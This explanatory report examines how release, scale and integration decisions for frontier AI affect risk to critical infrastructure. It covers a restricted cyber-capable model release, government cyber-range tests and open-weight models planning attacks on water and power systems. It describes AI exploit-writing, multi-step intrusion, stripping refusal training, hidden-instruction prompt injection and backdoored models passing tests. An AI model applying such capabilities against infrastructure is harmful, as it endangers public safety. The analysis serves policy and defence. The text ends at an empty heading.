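# Frontier AI in critical infrastructure: how decisions on release, scale and integration change the risk of large-scale harm

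## Critical infrastructure and the three decisions that shape risk

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, communications, health care and finance, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. The companies and agencies that run these systems are adopting frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and attackers can use the same models against infrastructure from outside. How much harm could follow depends partly on what a model can do and partly on three decisions about it: whether to release it and to whom, how many users and organisations come to rely on it, and what data and equipment it is connected to.

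The standard American definition of critical infrastructure dates from the weeks after the attacks of September 2001, when Congress defined it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economy, or the health and safety of its people. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that this is still the law, and that whether an asset is critical depends on how serious the consequences of losing it would be. Officials have found this test hard to apply. The federal database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Policy has since shifted somewhat from guarding listed assets towards keeping functions going, on the view that any one asset matters less when the system around it can work without it. By the same reasoning,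 an AI model that appears on no list could become critical once enough hospitals or utilities cannot work without it.

### Office computing and operational technology

Most infrastructure organisations use two kinds of computing. Office computing, or information technology (IT), handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches.

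The basic unit of OT is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides it into three parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the reading with a target (the set point) and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a breaker, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers also nest loops, so that one loop's measurement determines another's set point. An error in the outer loop then gives the inner loop the wrong set point.

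An IT department can install a security update soon after it appears, often automatically, and reboot, but an OT engineer usually can't. The vendor and the operator both have to test the update first, because the control software is specialised and sensitive to small delays. Since the plant runs continuously, a realistic trial needs a separate test system that behaves like the real one. The operator may then have to revalidate the whole system, and must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Restarting can halt production or interrupt a supply. The age of the equipment adds to these problems. By NIST's figures, IT components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, with some systems passing 20, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Many older devices also lack the memory for encryption or logging, and an operator who adds outside security software without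 the vendor's approval can lose support for the equipment.

All this favours attackers, since vulnerabilities in OT tend to stay open longer than those in office software. It also makes OT poorly suited to frontier AI, because a model that its developer replaces every few months is hard to use with a controller whose owner needs weeks to arrange a single change.

So far, large language models have mostly stayed on the business side of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US infrastructure security agency wrote with eight other agencies in seven countries, places small predictive models in the operational layers and large language models in the business network, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant. But the two sides are less separate than they used to be, because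 operators have moved much of their operational technology from isolated, proprietary equipment to standard computers and network protocols, with remote access.

### Models, agents and open weights

A model is the trained component that makes predictions or generates text. An AI system is the model plus the parts built around it, such as an interface or a content filter. Researchers use "frontier" loosely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI" interchangeably for systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can perform a variety of tasks. A stricter definition is more useful for thinking about release. It covers only general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, because a developer cannot hold back an ability that dozens of older models already have.

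An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this "with little to no human oversight", and lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples. An agent may already have acted on its mistake, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

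Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published for download. Anyone can run and modify such a model, including by training away its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

### Who decides what

Release is the decision about who may use a model and on what terms. The developer makes it, though governments can press for limits or impose them. The options range from keeping a model in-house to publishing its weights. The April 2026 version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions several in between, including gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which customers use a model that stays on the provider's servers. Restricted release means giving the model only to vetted organisations. A developer can later tighten or reverse any of these decisions except publishing weights, though doing so disrupts whoever has come to depend on the model. In-house use is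 also a release decision, and outsiders know much less about how developers make it, even though developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. The same paper contrasts AI with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers use their own thresholds and apply them in different ways.

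Scale is the number of users, copies or organisations that rely on the same model at once. Nobody decides it as a whole. It results from the developer setting prices and capacity, cloud providers offering the model to their customers, and each operator picking a supplier. A hospital choosing a product has little way of knowing how many other hospitals use the same model under a different brand. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that tools for listing the AI components inside a product remain immature, so operators cannot fully trace what they depend on. The danger is common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share one component.

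Integration means connecting a model to data, tools or equipment and giving it a set level of authority to act. Vendors and employees make part of this decision, although it formally belongs to the operator. Some OT devices now arrive with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to demand, by contract, details of such features and the ability to switch them off. Employees also use AI tools that their organisation has not approved or recorded, a practice known as shadow AI. Even where management does decide, it may be unclear which manager should do so. At a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to one another.

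Whoever integrates a model into a system also decides the fallback, whether deliberately or by neglect. The fallback is how the system keeps working, or stops safely, when its AI component fails or the supplier withdraws it. It is part of the deployment context, which is everything around a model that affects outcomes, including users, permissions, training, supervision and connected systems. Two organisations can run the same model in very different deployment contexts.

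Government has little control over integration, at least in the United States. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and the guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal efforts often depend on whether owners are willing to take part, invest and report breaches that may embarrass them. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended some of the arrangements officials and companies had used to coordinate since 2006, and told federal bodies to pass most infrastructure risk management to the states. A replacement for those arrangements was still under consideration a year later.

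### Two routes to harm

AI can harm infrastructure from inside or outside, a distinction that CSET also draws. The harm comes from inside when an AI system that an organisation has deployed fails or someone subverts it. The system might misread a sensor, invent a maintenance record, or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. An attacker can also use AI from outside, against infrastructure that may itself contain no AI.

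Different people can reduce the danger in each case. An operator can close much of the inside route by refusing to give a model authority over equipment, or by testing it and keeping a manual alternative. Refusing AI does not close the outside route, because a small water utility that has never bought an AI product still faces attackers who have one, and it had no say in the model's release. It has to rely on ordinary cybersecurity to protect equipment that is slow to patch. The two routes can also combine, as when an attacker uses one AI model to find a way to hijack another that already has access to a control network.

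### A plain formula for risk

CISA and its partners take their definition of risk from NIST: a composite of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. The simplest composite is a product, added up over all the systems concerned:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i p_i \times c_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that system $i$ suffers an AI-related failure in a given period, by either route, and $c_i$ is the consequence if it does.

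The following figures are invented to illustrate how the decisions affect risk. Suppose 50 water utilities use an AI assistant for paperwork, each has a 2% chance a year of an AI-related failure, and a failure costs $100,000 to fix. The expected loss is 50 × 0.02 × $100,000, or $100,000 a year. If the utilities then connect the assistant to their pumps, so that the same failure costs $20 million, the expected loss rises to $20 million a year, even though the model is just as reliable as before. Integration raises the expected loss here by increasing $c$, the cost of a failure.

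Suppose instead that the assistant stays with the paperwork and 500 utilities adopt it. The expected loss is $1 million, because the sum has ten times as many terms. If all 500 share one model, they may also fail on the same day. That alone leaves the yearly average unchanged but makes the worst case far more severe. Simultaneous failures also do more harm than the same failures on separate days, because a utility in trouble normally borrows staff from its neighbours, and they would be in trouble too.

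Release mainly affects $p$, which it can raise or lower. If it gives attackers a better tool and raises the probability from 2% to 3%, the expected loss rises from the original $100,000 to $150,000. If defenders get the tool first and fix enough vulnerabilities to bring the probability down to 1%, the expected loss falls to $50,000. Much of the argument over restricted release is about which effect is larger, and for how long.

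| Decision | Who takes it | What it changes | Term it mainly moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Developer, sometimes under government pressure | Who holds a capability | Probability, up or down |
| Scale | Developer, cloud provider and many operators, none of them for the whole | How many systems fail together | Number of systems in the sum, and how closely their failures coincide |
| Integration | Operator, with its vendors and staff | What one failure can reach | Consequence |

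These assignments are rough, because integration raises the probability of harm as well as its consequences. Each new connection gives attackers another way in, and CISA and its partners single out AI that exposes equipment to the internet.

The formula's results are also hard to trust, because good values for $p$ hardly exist and the harms have no common unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that economic loss, physical injury and the erosion of trust may not be comparable, and that it is unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. Traditional risk management has methods for weighting risks and accounting for dependence between them, but few researchers have examined whether these methods work for frontier AI. Developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and do not state a total. The formula is therefore best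 used only to ask which term a proposed decision changes and who bears the result.

### Five risk dynamics

The CSIRO review, published in August 2026, offers a finer breakdown. It is a systematization of knowledge (SoK), a type of computer security paper that sorts existing research. Thapa and colleagues argue that the usual ways of sorting, by type of attack or by stage in a system's life, leave out how a local fault becomes an infrastructure failure. They instead propose five "risk dynamics" and illustrate them with an imagined incident on an electricity grid.

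Capability emergence covers the new things that attackers and defenders can do with AI. The paper describes an imbalance between the two. An attacker can try a tool and discard it if it fails, while a defender in a power company must validate it, log its actions and get approval. Capability emergence is most closely related to the release decision.

Infiltration pathways are the ways a compromise enters before an AI system starts work: poisoned training data, tampered model files, corrupted reference documents and shadow AI. A model with a hidden backdoor can pass its acceptance tests if the test data never contain the trigger.

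Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure from one system to others through shared models, data flows or automated decisions. Physical failures may take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond, but failures that spread through software may not give them that time. Scale affects this risk most, although integration connects the systems.

Control authority concerns who is actually in charge when something goes wrong. An operator with the formal power to override an AI system may still fail to do so, because they habitually trust its output or because the system acts before anyone can check. How often this happens depends on how the system is integrated.

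Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure. The paper also counts it as prevention, because a company with no inventory of its AI tools has vulnerabilities it doesn't know about.

Thapa and colleagues searched research databases and official and industry reports for work from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. They wrote fifty questions, ten for each of the five dynamics, recorded which sources were relevant to each question, and merged the questions into 21 categories. They had settled on the dynamics before coding the sources, so the coding could add detail to them but was unlikely to overturn them. They acknowledge that a framework fixed in advance can hide risks that do not fit it.

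The result organizes the literature but contains no measurements, and it gives no probability for any of the five dynamics. Thapa and colleagues warn that their source counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often incidents occur. Of the 226 sources, 157 bear on capability emergence and only 23 on cross-system propagation, the dynamic most directly tied to large-scale harm. They attribute this shortage to the difficulty of observing such cascades and confirming that AI played a part in them.

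## Holding a model back: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model is general-purpose, but its skill with code makes it very good at finding security flaws and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's launch page for the restricted release, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security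 groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its first group had not represented power, water, health care and communications well. Many of the new organisations were vendors whose code others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

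### The argument for a head start

The flaws that Mythos Preview finds existed before the model did. A flaw does no harm until somebody finds it. A defender who finds it can fix it, while an attacker can exploit it until somebody else notices.

A model that makes security flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers benefit sooner. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can use it the same day. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. If everyone received the model at once, attackers would be ahead until that work was done. Giving it to defenders first lets them start the work before attackers have the model.

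Anthropic never presented this as a permanent solution. In June it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. A head start of length $H$ therefore protects a system from a given flaw only if

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{verify}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < H$$

where $H$ runs until attackers have a tool as good as the defenders'. This is a simplification, since skilled attackers also find flaws without AI. But it shows where the difficulty lies. Mythos Preview mainly shortens the first term, and the other three still depend largely on people.

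### From discovery to patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, gave the first detailed figures six weeks after the launch. By then, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic withheld most details to protect users who had not yet updated, and did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

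The figures for open-source software, the freely shared code inside most commercial products, are more informative. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be serious, so the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. Anthropic estimated that the scan had found almost 3,900 serious flaws in total, assuming that the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones.

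Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain each project's code, and knew of 75 that had been patched. That is 14% of the flaws it had reported and about 1% of those the model had flagged.

Anthropic gave three explanations. First, its disclosure policy gives maintainers 90 days, and most of that time had not yet passed. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count of fixes was probably too low. Third, many maintainers were overloaded, partly because other people were sending them poor bug reports written by AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

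Later figures can be used to test the first explanation. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings, last updated on 2 November. The dashboard's totals cover every level of severity and several Claude models, so they can't be compared with the 530 and 75. A post on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's text from 22 May, which gives a fairer baseline.

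| Open-source findings | 22 May, serious only | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, so part of the shortfall in May was due to the time patches take. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those five months, Anthropic's count rose by six or seven reports for each additional patch.

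The November figures may also include false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them, which lowered some totals between October and November.

Outsiders have checked parts of this record. An early count by VulnCheck, a vulnerability-tracking company, found 40 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of security flaws, that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. Anthropic listed 230 CVE records by November, so that count is now out of date. A later VulnCheck review showed that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings, and that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them. These results are a more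 lasting concern because other people were finding the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers.

Organisations can patch faster when they own the code. According to Anthropic, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own software, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. A weaker model whose users can fix the flaws it finds may therefore do more good than a stronger one whose findings are left waiting for a fix.

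### Patches reach operational technology last

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix. By then a web company may have little left to do, but a water utility still has most of the work ahead of it. One of the published findings is a high-severity flaw in open62541, a library that lets industrial machines exchange data. After the library's maintainers fix it, each manufacturer that built the library into a product has to produce and test new device software. The utility can start its own slow testing and scheduling only after that. If the manufacturer no longer supports the device, $t_{\text{install}}$ is unlimited, so no head start is long enough.

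Releasing a fix can temporarily increase the risk to machines that have not installed it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, which is still present in every machine running the old one. Capable models also speed up this comparison. Anthropic warned in May that a period of fast discovery and slow patching "presents new risks". OT operators are likely to be among the last to install a fix, so they could bear much of this risk while companies that patch faster get most of the benefit. No public data show how large the effect is.

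For such operators, measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time are more useful. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes safer default settings, a second login factor and thorough logs, all of which long predate Mythos.

Anthropic's own work has moved in this direction. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The mission's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides engineers and threat research, as well as models, to the people who protect OT in power, water and transport. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as a move beyond just giving defenders access. The partners include the security company CrowdStrike and the industrial manufacturer Hitachi. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin,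 2026) quotes a description of these OT systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

All this matters only if the model is as capable as Anthropic claimed. The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tested it twice. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes testing in April that began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. A year earlier, no model could complete any task at that level.

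These tasks test skills one at a time, so AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

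Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An operator who had found the April result reassuring about OT would have had to reconsider within weeks, although the model's name had not changed. For the same reason, a developer that bases release decisions on tests needs to repeat them on later versions.

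AISI notes that its test ranges had no human defenders and few defensive tools, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended ones. The risk to large banks and grid operators therefore remains uncertain. A small utility with no security staff is probably more like the test ranges. The results may also understate the model's abilities, since its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit.

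With Mythos Preview's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In a Firefox test cited by a University of Maryland commentary, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, compared with twice for the previous generation.

### Who got access, and for how long

Sceptics have asked whether Mythos Preview was special enough to justify its restricted release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, notes their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support this. GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had in April, though the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did better. This weakens the claim that Anthropic's model was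 unique, and it casts even more doubt on the head start, because a rival had roughly caught up on one demanding test by May.

Restricting the release is unlikely to give defenders a long lead. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models beat that trend. Open-weight models are also catching up. The early end of Anthropic's own 6-to-12-month estimate fell in December 2026, when seven in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported still had no known patch. Even a few months' warning is better than none, and the partners have been repairing their own code in the meantime. These benefits justify the restriction as a temporary measure, whose value depends on how quickly people use the extra time.

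The choice of partners drew complaints early on. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May, citing anonymous sources, that the people deciding who got access first weren't thinking in terms of operational technology (OT). In Australia, Capital Brief found that Anthropic had briefed operators of energy, water and health services in April on AI-assisted attacks without mentioning that Mythos was about to appear.

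Anthropic answers that large software makers protect everyone who uses their code, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the fix reaches every hospital that runs the software. This is a good argument for shared software, but it does not cover a utility's own misconfigured network or a controller from a small manufacturer. The June expansion addressed some of these gaps. A small water company that received the model would still need someone to run it and act on the results. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) observed that the federal government, which normally connects technology vendors with such utilities, was in a dispute with Anthropic and had cut CISA's resources over the previous year.

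Each organisation given access to the model adds to the risk that outsiders will get to use it. Suppose each had a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, this invented figure would give about a 40% chance of at least one breach a year, and with 200 about 87%. There is little public evidence that a breach has happened. OKDiario, a Spanish news site, refers to an incident in which outsiders reportedly reached Mythos through a third party, but it is a weak source for such a serious claim. The organisations use the model on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so Anthropic can close a compromised account.

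Anthropic stood to gain commercially from the release, which was good publicity and introduced its most expensive product to some of the world's largest software buyers. Once their credits run out, participants pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. Anthropic is also the source of most of the figures on how well Glasswing has worked. AISI, which had nothing to sell, found that the model's abilities were real, and Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't prove that the danger was exaggerated. But claims about the programme's benefits deserve more outside checking than they have had.

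### When prevention fails

Another objection applies to release restrictions in general, even well-run ones. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argued in March that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. The policies set internal thresholds and commit the company to withhold a model that crosses them, but they give almost no guidance on how cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments should respond together if a dangerous capability gets out anyway. Mengesha notes that even prevention that works 99% of the time would sometimes fail.

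Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everybody benefits a little from a society that can absorb shocks, but the firm that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost alone. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players who didn't know the threshold for catastrophe stopped contributing to the common effort, even though they would have preferred everyone to cooperate. Mengesha expects AI companies and governments to behave similarly while they disagree about where the danger begins and can't see each other's plans.

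The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that spreads into research laboratories. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would then each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and contradictions, and run exercises. Participants might get lighter regulation or better access to public contracts for filing good plans, and could lose a bond if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

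Mengesha accepts that states and companies that distrust each other will not share such plans worldwide, and suggests starting with single countries or sectors and keeping the formats compatible. Nobody can force compliance, but Mengesha argues that an imperfect registry now could still do more good than a perfect one later. Mengesha also concedes that organisations might file plans they could never carry out, or mistake a filed plan for readiness. The paper offers an argument and some precedents, mainly from nuclear safety and public health, but gives no evidence that a registry would work for AI.

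Part of this criticism does not apply to Glasswing, which uses the restriction period to repair software. Mengesha also accepts that prevention deserves most of the effort. But the central complaint still applies. In its May and June updates, Anthropic urges software makers to patch faster and operators to harden their networks, without setting out who would do what when attackers get a comparable model. In the University of Maryland commentary, a writer who spent four years at CISA makes a related point about a proposal for compulsory government vetting before release, calling it "the wrong chokepoint" for the people who run infrastructure.

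The US government has since filled part of the gap. On 14 July, as S&P Global reported, it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to send defenders in government and industry a prioritised list of threats and fixes. This should help a utility decide which of several hundred patches to install first. However, Gold Eagle only shares information and does not commit anyone to a particular response.

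### One model under two names, and a pause

By November Anthropic had replaced the single restricted model with two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A government order had suspended access to the restricted Mythos line in June. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that officials then let selected organisations back in.

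In April, outsiders could not use the capability at all. Since the split, Fable's users have had access to the capable model, and safeguards are meant to stop them from using it to produce an exploit. These safeguards include misuse classifiers, which are programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. This is difficult in cybersecurity because a request to find a flaw in a piece of software can look the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker. A stricter classifier blocks more attackers but also more legitimate users, such as a utility's contractor. In June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for general release.

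On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the problem had returned with newer models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own staff's use of one such model while it strengthened monitoring. The essay separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Johnson's article partly merges with the release pause. The training delay leaves the current models on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

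Amodei (2026) had given the general reason for the pause in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rules out stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's restraint. Until they do, the pause lengthens defenders' head start only against Anthropic's own future models. The pause did not obviously do the company much harm with investors, as its shares reportedly rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

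Anthropic kept expanding access to its restricted models. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, it opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted American public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud that serves government customers (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

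## Publishing weights: open models and attacks on water and power systems

Anthropic could split Mythos into two products and pause its newer models because all of these models run on servers that it or its cloud partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control and can no longer see how people use the model or block anyone from using it.

Publishing weights also disables most safeguards, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (summer 2026) explains. Monitoring, misuse classifiers and account bans work only when users must go through the developer's servers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the published weights, but people who download them can often undo it. When AISI gave hacking tasks to two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the models'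 safeguards barely hindered them.

The two models performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview. If the gap holds, though, by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model roughly as good at hacking as today's best.

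A web company can patch its servers in that time, but a utility that installs a pump controller in 2027 may still be running it in 2042, and will face every open model published in between. If a model published in 2028 can find a way into the controller, it can still do so in 2042, because the controller does not improve and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches years before. The decision to publish a model can therefore affect operators of such equipment for decades, even if its developer expects it to be out of date within a year.

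### The Frenos test

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reported the main results in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Frenos gave the models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps towards a specific objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which required a complete attack plan.

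| Models | Successful attempts at a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Best three models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The best three must have been closed models, since no open one did better than 36.2%. The best open model beat three models that Frenos placed at the frontier, but the ten models averaged 252 attempts each, and with samples of that size the difference between 36.2% and 31.9% could easily be chance. The differences between the best open model and the best closed ones, and between the foreign and American open models, are far too large to be chance.

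Frenos did not name the models, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. A model that can't plan an attack and a model that refuses to would both score badly. The distinction matters a lot for open models because users can often train away a refusal but can't easily add a missing skill.

Frenos also benefits commercially from alarming findings, because it sells simulated attack testing to industrial operators. Its partner Claroty (2026) describes this service in a press release. Frenos's commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the figures, but outsiders can't repeat the test without the models' names.

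A plan on paper also leaves out most of what makes an attack difficult. Frenos supplied information that a real attacker would have to collect, and the models had no network to break into and no staff to avoid. Real plants also differ from their documentation. A pump may be out of service, or a mechanical relief valve may prevent damage regardless of the software's commands. An attacker could ask for several plans, and at a 36.2% success rate, three independent attempts would produce at least one good plan about 74% of the time, but a novice would have no way of telling which plans were good.

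However, the test may understate what attackers could achieve. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and better tools around the models might have improved their scores. Some industrial systems are also so sensitive to unexpected commands that a badly planned attack could interrupt service even if it failed.

### Attacks on simulated networks and laboratory equipment

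Tests that require a model to carry out the attack are better evidence. AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt got past the third. The Mythos Preview checkpoint that completed the range in May was therefore a large advance on models only a few months older.

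The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, they went from a foothold at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells cybersecurity services, and the laboratory lacked the plant staff who might notice equipment behaving oddly. Even so, the result undermines the hope that unfamiliar industrial equipment would be enough to stop a general-purpose model.

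AISI's earlier ranges were open to the criticism that their designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. In December AISI reported on a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Zero Energy simulates office computing, so the result does not show that the models could operate a plant. However, attackers usually have to get through an office network before they can reach a plant's controls.

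Those AISI results all came from closed models. The most informative test of an open one is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 and was about to publish its weights. On AISI's 32-step corporate range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do.

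That study did not test Kimi K3 on an industrial range. The model's weaknesses elsewhere suggest that it would have done worse than Mythos Preview, but this is an inference rather than a measurement.

### What AI added to real attacks

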